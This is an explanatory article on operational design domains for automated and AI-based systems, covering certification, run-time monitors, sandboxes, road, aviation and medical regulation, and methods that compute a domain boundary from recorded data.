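# Sandboxing AI systems outside their certified operating domains, and how the boundaries of those domains are defined

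## Operating domains, certification and sandboxes explained

An operating domain is the set of stated conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system and an authority has approved it. Engineers usually call it the operational design domain (ODD), a term from driving automation. The standard definition, reproduced in FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) as part of a glossary of automated mobility, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has adopted similar wording for machine-learning components in aircraft. Nobody has vouched for the system's behaviour outside its domain, so there it must stop, hand over to a person or a simpler controller, or continue inside a sandbox, which is an environment with enforced limits on what the system can reach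 and affect.

A transport authority might certify a driverless delivery vehicle for dry urban roads at up to 50 km/h. Certification means that an authority or an independent assessor has accepted a system, on evidence, for use within a stated operating domain. The maker sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated domain. Ryan and McDermid write in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that every safety case should describe that domain. The description is needed because testing might support the claim that the vehicle is safe on dry urban roads at up to 50 km/h, but no finite amount of testing could support the claim that it is safe in all conditions.

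### Why certification names its conditions

Conventional engineering has long worked this way. Suppose a company sells a controller for electric motors and rates it for air temperatures from −20 °C to 60 °C. Its designers chose capacitors and solder that hold up across that range, its laboratory tested units at both ends, and anyone with a materials handbook can predict roughly what goes wrong at 80 °C. A cheap sensor detects when the air temperature leaves the range, and a switch can then cut the power. Ryan and McDermid also use a temperature range as an example. They say the method works because designers can build the parts to suit the environment, and because the human operator understands that environment much as the designers did and can act when conditions change.

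The US aviation regulator likewise approves each aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and has no procedure for approving a "generic" aircraft for every purpose. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses this precedent to argue that general-purpose AI models also need operating domains, because without them, the models have too many possible uses for their risk to be assessed.

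A formula makes the dependence on conditions exact. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from the numerical ceilings that aviation sets on failures: a failure with only minor effects, for instance, may occur at most once in a thousand flight hours. To compare a learned model with such a ceiling, let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input such as a camera image, and $\Pr(x)$ the frequency with which that input turns up. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 when the model's answer to $x$ is wrong and 0 when it is right. The probability of failure is then

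$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x).$$

A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so the indicator for each input never changes. The only randomness in the formula comes from $\Pr(x)$, which describes how often each input occurs in the world. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector errs on one dry-road image in 100,000 and on one wet-road image in 100. On dry roads its failure rate is 0.001%. If 2% of the images come from wet roads, the rate rises to about 0.021%, roughly twenty-one times as high, even though the software is the same. A failure rate therefore means little without stated conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certificates that set a ceiling on the probability of failure. The ceiling is fixed in advance and holds only over the certified domain.

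### Why a learned system is harder to rate

Engineers trained the delivery vehicle's model to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, rather than writing rules for it. They collected labelled images, and a training procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the component's specification, where an ordinary component would have a written one. This specification is always incomplete, because no team can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the model gives suitably intermediate answers for inputs that fall between the examples. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that certification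 requires developers to specify the operating conditions fully, although they mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot.

A learned model also has nothing like the motor controller's thermometer. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step and ran an image classifier on them. It labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightening factor rose from 2 to 4. Brightness is easy to measure, but these figures show no level at which the classifier stopped working, since it mislabelled some of the originals and still labelled some of the brightest pictures correctly.

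Such measurements miss other failures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that, in software that reads runway images, an image can look normal and yield a confident answer even though the internal features on which the model usually bases that answer are missing. A model may also have learned to depend on the wrong features. The National Academies describe a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. A snow detector would have warned of the classifier's limits, but nobody would have thought to add one.

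### Four sets of conditions

It is easy to run together four different things:

- The operating domain is what someone has written down: dry urban roads, up to 50 km/h.
- The training distribution is the mix of situations that the training data represent.
- The conditions met in use are whatever the vehicle actually drives into.
- The safe set contains the conditions in which the vehicle does in fact behave safely, whether or not anyone knows it.

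We can picture every possible situation as a point on a sheet of paper, with an outline drawn around each set. The table shows where seven imagined situations fall on that sheet.

| Situation | Operating domain | Training distribution | Met in use | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry street at noon, ordinary traffic | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| Dry street, low sun straight into the camera, missing from the recordings | inside | outside | inside | outside |
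| Dry street, grey van against a grey wall, familiar from training but misread | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| Dry street with tram tracks, handled well, on no delivery route | inside | outside | outside | inside |
| Light drizzle, which the recordings happened to include | outside | inside | inside | inside |
| Motorway at 90 km/h, recorded by a human-driven test car | outside | inside | outside | outside |
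| Flooded underpass | outside | outside | inside | outside |

None of the four outlines lies wholly within another. A good developer tries to align them by collecting training data that matches the domain and keeping the vehicle within it, but nothing guarantees that they will coincide.

Distribution shift is a gap between the training distribution and the conditions a system meets in use. The National Academies give three causes. The training data may have covered part of the domain thinly, it may have come from a simulator that differs from the real world, or cases that were rare in training may become common, as when a hospital serving military veterans adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. None of these requires the system to leave its domain. If a school opens on the delivery route, for example, the road is still dry and urban, but there are far more children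 on it.

The gaps appear in practice. Dario and colleagues checked a public collection of 12,212 synthetic training images for runway detection against an operating domain written for that task, an approach cone with limits on the aircraft's distance, angles and attitude. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, lay inside. The check covered only geometry because the images had no weather data. The training distribution also differs from the safe set. One classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, even though no input could be closer to the training data.

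Guérin and colleagues call the inputs that a model gets right its "model scope", written $D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. The conditions in which a whole vehicle is safe form a related but different set, because a vehicle at walking pace may do no harm when its detector misses a parked bicycle, and a vehicle that detects every pedestrian may still slide into one on ice. In *Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guide for road vehicles, Hawkins traces the limits of a domain to both what the vehicle can perceive and how reliably it can act.

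The most serious mismatch is a domain that extends beyond the safe set, a problem that Waymo, the US robotaxi company, had twice in 2026. In April, an unoccupied car in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, then drove in (ABC7 News, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026). A recall notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), listed up to 3,791 affected driving systems. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation", according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). New weather rules and map changes kept the cars away from conditions in which they were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road.

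The autumn case concerned freeways, which California had until then permitted. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. The recall documents, summarised by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. On 11 November the state added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, and the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

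Both restrictions are broader than the problems they address. Waymo ruled out certain weather because of flooded roads, and all freeways because of closed lanes. A domain of "freeways, except closed lanes" would have required the cars to recognise closed lanes reliably, which they had failed to do.

### State the domain, monitor it, act outside it

Hawkins says that once the operating conditions are written down, the maker must show that the vehicle can operate safely within them, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. It can do this by handing control to a human driver or by entering a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped or reduced state. If the maker cannot show enough safety within the stated conditions, Hawkins advises restricting them further.

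Suppose the delivery vehicle is driving at 45 km/h on a dry street when it starts to rain. A run-time monitor, the component that checks whether the system is still in its domain, has to check three conditions. It can get the speed from the wheels and use a map and a satellite position to determine whether the road is urban. Checking whether the road is dry is harder. A rain sensor detects drops on the windscreen, but it misses a road that is still wet an hour after a shower or wet from a burst main on a cloudless day. A camera could judge the road surface, but only with another learned model, and the National Academies warn that a domain detector that relies on a learned component inherits that component's errors.

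If the monitor does detect the rain, the vehicle can stop at the kerb and wait. It can also hand over to a remote operator, or to a simpler controller that only follows the kerb to the next parking bay. Or the main system can keep driving in confinement, with a separate mechanism that caps its speed at 10 km/h and blocks turns across traffic. Confinement keeps the deliveries moving, but somebody has to show that the vehicle is safe at 10 km/h in the rain, so the confined mode amounts to a second operating domain that needs separate evidence.

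### Three meanings of "sandbox"

The word "sandbox" comes from computer security, where it means isolated execution of an untrusted program, with restricted access to files, networks and other resources. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) traces how people in AI have extended the term to test environments such as simulators, cyber ranges for rehearsing attacks, and rigs that connect real hardware to a simulated world. Lawyers and regulators use it to mean a trial in which a company tests a product under an authority's supervision. The European Union's AI Act provides for such trials, which it calls "regulatory sandboxes".

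For the delivery vehicle, isolated execution enforces the 10 km/h cap. It limits the damage a bad decision can do but does not prove that the decisions are good. A test environment would be a simulated city in the rain, where engineers can repeat one awkward junction ten thousand times without risk to anyone. Its results apply to real streets only to the extent that the simulated water, tyres and cameras resemble real ones. In a supervised legal trial, the authority might allow ten vehicles out in the rain for six months and ask for regular reports. Such a trial need not involve technical isolation. Singh and colleagues insist that taking part in one is not technical validation, because a well-supervised pilot can leave the simulator's realism, the containment and the resistance to attack untested.

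They also propose a standard form for any claim based on a sandbox: the system had this property over these scenarios, within this environment, under these assumptions and with this method of measurement. Such a claim can support a conclusion about the open road but cannot prove it.

### Why everything rests on the boundary

If the operating domain includes conditions outside the safe set, even a flawless monitor will report that the vehicle is in its domain under those conditions, so neither the fallback nor confinement will begin. For example, a monitor that checked only whether a road was permitted would not have raised an alarm when Waymo's cars entered the closed lanes, because they were on freeways, which were permitted.

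Defining the boundary in more detail helps only up to a point. Several groups have published long checklists of what a road vehicle's domain should mention, from cloud cover to toll booths, and Hawkins notes that none of them would claim to guarantee completeness. Added detail makes a domain more precise, but the definition soon becomes too large to work with. The National Academies add that roads and hospitals are "open worlds", in which a system will meet new kinds of object or disease without leaving its domain. Developers can train detectors for novelty and for domain exits, but the detectors' validity depends on the training data having varied in every way that matters, which nobody can check before deployment.

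Specialists disagree about whether to focus on the human-written description of the operating domain or on the trained model. Ryan and McDermid think that polishing the description will at best "plug a few more holes", and that it breeds false confidence, because fog or rain may affect people and models quite differently. They would rather probe the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works, then design the monitors and fallbacks around that domain, though they say they are unsure how feasible this is. Dario and colleagues point out a strong advantage of the human-written domain, which is that engineers can verify, and an authority can certify, a monitor that checks explicit rules about speed, position or weather. Engineers would have to find another way to justify trust in a boundary recovered from inside a neural network.

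## How an operating domain is written down for cars, aircraft and medical software

Road, aviation and medical regulators all expect a written description of the operating domain before a system goes into service. Road engineers describe streets, weather and traffic. Aviation engineers describe the operating conditions for the aircraft system, then write a second description for the learned component inside it. Makers of medical software mostly describe which patients the software is for and what it is meant to do.

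### Road vehicles

The usual definition, given in the previous section, comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. The French transport ministry's mobility directorate restates it with the words "including (but not limited to)" before the limits it names (DGITM, 2022). The definition therefore gives examples of what a domain may contain without specifying what every domain must include.

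Each automated feature of a car has its own domain, so a car with a motorway pilot and a parking pilot has two. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rule-making, describes domains feature by feature. The top two levels of automation also differ by domain. A level 4 system drives without a human on standby only inside its domain, while a level 5 system would do so everywhere.

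ISO's *Road Vehicles*, the international standard that engineers cite as ISO 34503, provides the list that J3016 lacks. It is a hierarchical taxonomy, a tree of conditions that branches from general headings to particular ones, together with rules for writing a domain in those terms. The tree has three main branches:

- Scenery is whatever stays put, such as road types, lanes, junctions, bridges and roadworks.
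- Environmental conditions include weather, airborne dust and smoke, light, and radio connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the moving objects, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself, whose speed belongs here.

The ISO standard drew on PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020. BSI, the British standards body, wanted makers to define a system's capabilities and limits and explain them to users, which it called "informed safety". BSI (2025) has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a practical guide to the ISO standard.

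For the delivery vehicle of the previous section, a short specification with invented limits might look like this:

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Urban streets on the approved map, speed limit up to 50 km/h |
| Scenery | Surface | Dry asphalt, including patches of loose grit |
| Scenery | Clear view ahead | At least 30 m |
| Scenery | Junctions | Traffic lights or give-way signs; no level crossings |
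| Environment | Rain, snow, fog | None |
| Environment | Light | Daylight |
| Environment | Data link | Working connection to the remote operator |
| Moving objects | Other road users | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Moving objects | Own speed | Up to 50 km/h; up to 20 km/h beside a school at opening and closing times |

The table has no row for gradient, so whether a steep hill is inside the domain depends on a convention that the specification has to state. Under a restrictive convention, anything unlisted is outside the domain, so the maker has promised nothing about hills. A permissive convention includes anything unlisted, so the maker must give the authority evidence that the vehicle is safe on every hill in the delivery area.

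The restrictive reading is the cautious one, and it limits what the maker must prove. Taken literally, though, it would put the vehicle out of domain almost all the time, since no table lists manhole covers, pigeons or Christmas lights. It also doesn't change what the vehicle does. Engineers build the run-time monitor from the rows of the table, so if there is no row for gradient, they have no reason to make the monitor read a slope sensor. The vehicle will drive up the hill under either reading, and the choice between them determines who is responsible if it then rolls back into a cyclist.

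A table written for human readers also leaves ambiguities that software cannot resolve. ASAM, an automotive standards association, addresses this with OpenODD, a machine-readable format meant for simulation and other automatic processing. The OpenODD concept paper requires descriptions that engineers can search, exchange and extend, and attributes that they can measure and verify. "Patches of loose grit" would fail the last requirement unless the description specified how much grit there was and what share of the lane it covered.

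### Taxonomies and ontologies

A taxonomy lists parameters and gives each a permitted range. Call the parameters $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and their ranges $R_1, \dots, R_k$. The domain is then a box,

$$D_{\text{box}} = R_1 \times R_2 \times \cdots \times R_k,$$

in which every combination of individually permitted values is permitted. An ontology also records how the parameters bear on one another, in the form of constraints $c_1, \dots, c_m$:

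$$D = \{\, p \in D_{\text{box}} : c_j(p) \text{ holds for every } j \,\}.$$

Some constraints remove combinations that cannot occur, such as snowfall at 25 °C, which would otherwise swell the list of situations to test. Others remove combinations that can occur and are dangerous. The delivery vehicle needs one of the second kind. On a level road, a vehicle with speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and tyre friction $\mu$ can stop within its clear view $s$ only if

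$$v t + \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g} \le s,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a reaction time of half a second, with friction of 0.7 on clean dry asphalt and 0.3 on grit. At 50 km/h on clean asphalt the vehicle stops in about 21 m, well within a 30 m view. At 30 km/h on grit it needs about 16 m. At 50 km/h on grit it needs about 40 m, which is fine on a long straight street but not just below the brow of a hill, where it can see 30 m. The table permits 50 km/h, grit and a 30 m view, and any two of them are harmless without the third. All three together mean that the vehicle cannot stop for a child standing just over the brow.

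An engineer who writes the inequality into the specification does not have to ban grit or hills, because the vehicle may take the gritty brow at 42 km/h. This is why the people drafting guidance on the UN regulations described below are interested in dependencies. In April 2026 WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick, proposed that the guidance should refer to links between "attributes and their respective values", according to GlobalAutoRegs. This small change is useful because speed and view are linked as attributes, whereas grit matters to the delivery vehicle only at certain values of both.

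### What the UN regulations require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported. There are two parallel texts because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, while Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

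Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected the rules to do so in roughly a month. Under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), governments have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries do. The global technical regulation binds nobody directly, since each country decides whether to bring it into its own law.

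Manufacturers must describe the operating domain under four headings, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft that a UN working party approved in January:

- geographic limits
- roadway characteristics, including road type, condition and speed limits
- environmental conditions, including weather and lighting
- dynamic elements, such as other road users and the traffic context

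The drafting group reported in May that it had since accepted minor amendments. The headings closely resemble those of ISO 34503, except that geography has its own heading. Sidley adds that the rules set no numerical performance requirements. A manufacturer chooses how wide a domain to declare, then argues in its safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk within that domain.

The first versions do not set a common vocabulary for describing operating domains. A May list of matters they leave out includes an "ODD description taxonomy", which has moved to a second phase of work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a new group is due to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and to deliver draft amendments by January 2029. A guidance document, due for adoption in March 2027, will advise on how to define a domain but will not add obligations. In the meantime, one company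 may declare "light rain" and another "wet roads" for what is physically the same street, and the authority has to work out whether the two domains match.

### Aviation's two levels

EASA separates two descriptions that road engineers tend to merge. The operational domain (OD) states the conditions under which the whole AI-based system should work. The operational design domain (ODD) does the same for the machine-learning component alone. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) warns that the names can cause confusion, because a car engineer's ODD corresponds to EASA's OD.

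The component's ODD has to be the more detailed of the two because engineers use it to judge data. It gives the range of each parameter and its distribution, meaning how often each value occurs. Engineers use the ranges to check whether the training set is complete and the distributions to check whether it is representative. A set with one dusk image and a million noon images would cover the range of daylight but would not be representative for an aircraft that mostly lands at dusk. Engineers also use the ODD to estimate how well the model will perform on inputs it has not seen, and to specify what the component should do with data unlike its training data.

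EASA asks developers to trace the component's parameters back to the system's, but prescribes no method for doing so. Werner and colleagues propose one in five steps:

1. Describe the intended operation, including who uses the system, which tasks fall to people and which to the machine, and some scenarios in which the system is outside its designed conditions.
2. Write the operational domain as a table.
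3. Break the system into functions and identify those that rely on machine learning.
4. Derive the component's ODD, with ranges and distributions.
5. Use that ODD to choose the model's inputs and shape its architecture.

They tried the method on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system in which neural networks compress large tables of precalculated advice to pilots, and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same task had. The case was favourable because a collision-avoidance network takes a few physical quantities, such as relative altitude and climb rate, which appear under the same names in the description of the airspace. The tracing is far harder for a network that processes camera images, because it has no such inputs.

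None of this is binding yet. EASA set out the two levels in a concept paper, now in its second issue, which it describes as a first set of usable objectives and not definitive guidance. The concept paper covers systems that assist or team up with humans, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The formal rules are still a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA drafted them in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, gives the proposal's date as 10 November 2025. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, but the conference paper's list of recent work doesn't include one. The newest item on that list is a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June.

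The European body EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which will describe a process for certifying AI in aviation products. Its concept of a component's ODD is similar to EASA's. The standard was unpublished in February 2026, when Werner and colleagues expected it to appear within the year.

### Medical software and its intended use

A regulator clears medical software for an "intended use", the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for. In the United States, the accompanying "indications for use" specify the disease or condition and the patients concerned. The European equivalent of intended use is "intended purpose", which authorities determine from the label, the instructions and the sales material. A typical statement, in a hypothetical case, might be "software to help radiologists notice bleeding in head CT scans of adults",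 which specifies a user, a task, a kind of image and a group of patients.

The statement does not name the make of scanner, the radiation dose, the image reconstruction software, or the number of scans waiting in the queue. It omits these details because its legal purpose is to fix the claims a company may make and to help decide how strictly the regulator must examine the product. Both depend mainly on the illness and on what happens if the software is wrong. There is also usually a clinician between the output and the patient, who has long been expected to notice an unusable scan. Instructions for use may list compatible equipment, but seldom in nearly as much detail as the delivery vehicle's table.

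The omission matters for learned software. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the new one produces smoother images, the model receives images unlike those it was trained on. The hospital is still within the intended use, because the patients and the purpose are the same.

Workflow can change in the same way. In healthcare guidance published by the University of York, the SAM demonstrator project advises designers to define operating scenarios from work as staff actually do it, rather than from an abstract view of what they should do. Its example is an autonomous infusion pump, which needs a nurse to step in if a patient deteriorates unexpectedly. The project suggests two ways to find out what happens on the ward. Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal into smaller goals and steps, with a plan stating their order, for instance "repeat steps 1 and 2 until the alarm sounds, then do step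 3". The functional resonance analysis method examines how much each function varies from day to day and how those variations combine. For example, it may be tolerable if a nurse is sometimes slow to answer alarms, or if a pump sometimes raises them late, but not if both happen on the same night. A domain defined only as "adult intensive-care patients" does not account for such combinations.

### Where written domains fail

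Some conditions are never listed, and sometimes a whole category is missing. In its comments on the UN guidance, WMG pointed out that the regulations' concept of a domain does not define traffic behaviour. It covers the types of road user and the density of traffic, but not how people drive. If the delivery vehicle moved to a city with identical streets and equally heavy traffic, but where drivers routinely cut across at junctions, every row of its table would still hold. China raised a similar objection earlier in the UN talks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it proposed the broader term "Operational Design Conditions" because the ODD did not depend on the state of the driver. A car that relies on a person to take over is in a very different situation when that person is asleep, even if the road and the weather are the same.

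The number of combinations quickly becomes too large for anyone to review. A specification with ten attributes and five possible values for each has 1,125 pairs of values, which a committee could review. It also has 15,000 triples, such as the gritty brow of the hill, and nearly ten million full combinations. People writing an ontology can exclude only the dangerous combinations they think of. In the braking example, they had a formula from elementary physics to help them, but no such formula exists for the combination of low sun, a wet windscreen and a cyclist in a grey coat.

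Other limits, such as "no heavy rain", are clear to a human reader but can't be used by a machine as written. Meteorologists commonly set the threshold for heavy rain at around 7.6 mm an hour, but a rain gauge needs minutes to collect a reading and may be several kilometres from the vehicle. A windscreen sensor responds to drops on a small patch of glass, which a passing lorry can drench when no rain is falling. The engineers were probably worried about how far the camera could see and how well the tyres gripped, and rainfall rate measures neither. The vagueness also affects approval. A proposal for the UN guidance would allow assessors to run tests inside the domain, at its boundary or beyond it, but nobody can set up a test at the boundary of "heavy rain" without first choosing a number and a place to measure it.

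The hardest problem is translating limits between EASA's two levels. Some system-level limits translate easily. If the delivery vehicle must detect an adult 1.7 m tall at 30 m, and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the adult will be about 57 pixels high in the image, so the detector's ODD must include people who appear at that height. "Dry road" can't be translated this way, because dry asphalt may look pale, dark, patched or shiny, and no range of pixel values corresponds to dryness.

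The difficulty can be put generally. Let $o$ stand for the conditions that the specification lists, and $n$ for everything else that affects the image, such as dirt on the lens, the colour of a shopfront or the angle of a shadow. The camera turns both into an input $x = h(o, n)$. If $D_{\text{sys}}$ is the system's domain and $D_{\text{ML}}$ the component's, the two fit together only when

$$h(o, n) \in D_{\text{ML}} \quad \text{for every } o \in D_{\text{sys}} \text{ and every } n \text{ that can occur.}$$

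Engineers can work through the values of $o$ because they wrote the list, but they have no such list for $n$. Working back from an image to the conditions that produced it is no easier, since a grey blur may be fog, which is outside the domain, or a thumbprint on the lens, which the specification never mentioned. EASA's objective allows for this mismatch by requiring developers to trace the component's parameters to the system's only "when applicable".

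Domains are harder to write down for "end-to-end" driving systems, which go from perception to decision in a single model. Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that such systems raise concerns about how opaque their decision-making is. They also have no separate pedestrian detector whose domain engineers could define by a pedestrian's height in pixels. The network's domain has to describe whole streams of camera images, which no expert can do in a table, so developers who want a boundary at that level have to fit one to recorded data.

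## Computing a domain boundary from recorded data

Developers can record the conditions in which a system has operated and compute a boundary around them, instead of listing permitted conditions in advance. Each record becomes a point with one coordinate per parameter. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system, for example, might log the other aircraft's relative altitude, its own rate of climb and the seconds until the two aircraft are closest. Christensen, Köster and colleagues propose this method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) for complex systems, where experts struggle to write down the links between parameters. Recordings reflect those links because they contain only combinations that occurred.

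### Ranges and convex hulls

The simplest boundary is a box, like the one in the previous section, that runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each parameter. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that most work in chemical process engineering limits learned models this way. A box suits data from simulations run over a regular grid, because such data fill it. Records from a working plant usually leave parts of the box empty, because quantities such as temperature and pressure tend to rise and fall together.

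A convex hull fits more closely. For points on paper, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, it contains every weighted average of the recorded points $x_i$:

$$\text{hull} = \Big\{ \sum_i w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

The hull leaves out the empty corners of the box, but it includes all the space between records, even where nothing was recorded. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle.

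Hulls and boxes fit worse when the data form separate clusters. One of Christensen and colleagues' test shapes consists of two discs of radius 1.5, centred at (−2.5, −2.5) and (2.5, 2.5). The discs cover about 14 square units, their hull 28 and their box 64, so half of the hull and 78% of the box contain no data. If a vehicle has driven only on bare roads at 15 °C and on packed snow at −15 °C, the hull of its records includes thin snow at 0 °C, when melting ice can be more slippery than anything the vehicle has driven on.

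With many parameters, the hull has the opposite fault and excludes almost everything. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about $N$ points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point drawn the same way almost certainly falls inside the hull if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and almost certainly outside if $N$ is smaller. For 100 parameters, that threshold is about 11 trillion records.

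They found the same pattern in three standard image collections, using features computed inside a trained neural network. The hull of the training images contained at least 90% of the new images when they kept 10 of the network's 512 features, but at most 14% when they kept 30. Neural networks still classify such images well. Schweidtmann and colleagues had described staying inside the hull as necessary, though not sufficient, for a valid prediction, but it does not seem to be necessary with this many parameters.

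Other methods follow the data more closely. Schweidtmann and colleagues first search the data for holes and separate clusters by growing a circle around each point and noting which gaps persist as the circles merge. If they find either, they train a one-class support vector machine, which learns a curved outline from accepted examples alone. Schultz and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training point and adds up the bumps, so a new point near many records scores higher than one near a single stray record.

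### How the kernel method works

Christensen and colleagues' method also places a bump, or kernel, on each record. Developers first set aside some in-domain records at random for later use. They merge any remaining records that the sensors could not tell apart, so that ten minutes spent in one state count once. Each record that is left becomes an anchor point $x_i$ with a local affinity, a score for how close a condition $x$ is to it:

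$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x - x_i)\right).$$

The score is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate controlled by the matrix $\Sigma_i$. The method uses only the diagonal of $\Sigma_i$, which holds one squared width for each parameter.

A second formula combines the scores into a global affinity:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

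The function $\alpha(x)$ has the same form as the probability that at least one of $N$ independent events happens. A condition $x$ is in the domain when $\alpha(x) \ge \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

The boundary depends heavily on the widths because weak scores accumulate. A thousand anchors that each contribute 0.001 give a global affinity of about 0.63, even though none of them is near the point being scored. If the widths stay fixed, adding data therefore pushes the boundary outwards. In a two-dimensional test with fixed widths, the farthest wrongly accepted point moved from 1.0 to 3.4 units beyond the true boundary as the number of anchors grew.

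The method therefore bases the widths on $\tilde d$, the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour. No kernel is wider than $\tilde d\sqrt{\ln N}$, and an anchor far from its neighbours gets a much narrower one. With this rule, the excess in the same test shrank to 0.1 units. The narrow kernels also limit the influence of an isolated record, which is useful if the record is a mistake but a drawback if it shows a rare, legitimate condition.

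If developers also have records known to be out of domain, they choose a maximum affinity $\xi$ for those records, lower than $\zeta$. The algorithm finds the out-of-domain record with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats until no out-of-domain record exceeds $\xi$. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends after a finite number of steps. The algorithm provides no guarantee about dangerous conditions that nobody recorded.

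Finally, the records set aside at the start determine the threshold $\zeta$. Developers choose a false-exclusion rate $\varepsilon$, the share of legitimate conditions they are willing to reject, and sort the $N_{\text{cal}}$ held-out records by affinity. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest value, where $k = \lfloor \varepsilon(N_{\text{cal}}+1) \rfloor$. With 999 held-out records and a rate of 10%, it is the hundredth lowest. A future in-domain record then has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the boundary, provided it comes from the same mix of conditions as the held-out ones. This procedure does not limit how many bad conditions the boundary lets in.

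### An example with two anchors

Take a single parameter, with anchors at 0 and 1 and a width of 0.5 for both kernels. (The method's own rule gives 0.505 for these anchors.) The point 0.5 is one width from each anchor, so each local affinity is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$, and

$$\alpha(0.5) = 1 - (1 - 0.61)^2 \approx 0.85.$$

The point 2 is two widths from the nearer anchor and four from the other, so $\alpha(2) \approx 0.14$. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain runs from about −0.59 to 1.59. This includes the point 0.5, a condition that nobody has observed. If the parameter is a fan's speed in thousands of revolutions per minute, the fan may run normally at 0.5, or its mounting may resonate and crack.

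Suppose someone has seen the mounting crack at 0.5 and records that point as out of domain, with $\xi = 0.1$. If each step halves a squared width, the algorithm needs six steps, three for each anchor, to bring $\alpha(0.5)$ down to 0.04. The domain splits into two intervals, from −0.21 to 0.21 and from 0.79 to 1.21. The speed 1.4 is no longer in the domain, though it is far from the resonance, because a kernel shrinks on all sides at once. This side effect was modest in Christensen and colleagues' tests, where at most 5% of previously accepted in-domain points fell outside the new boundary.

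### Tests on known shapes and on aircraft

On the two discs, the kernel region's overlap with the true region was 0.855, against 0.488 for the hull, where 1 would be a perfect match. On a ring, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.892 and 0.898, because the hole took up only a sixteenth of the hull. The kernel method's errors lay mostly in a thin band along the edges, whereas the hull included the whole hole. Two standard density estimators ranked test points slightly better than the kernel method on every two-dimensional shape. Christensen and colleagues, who do not claim to estimate density better, emphasise that their method returns the same boundary for the same data, in any order, which makes the result easier for an authority to check.

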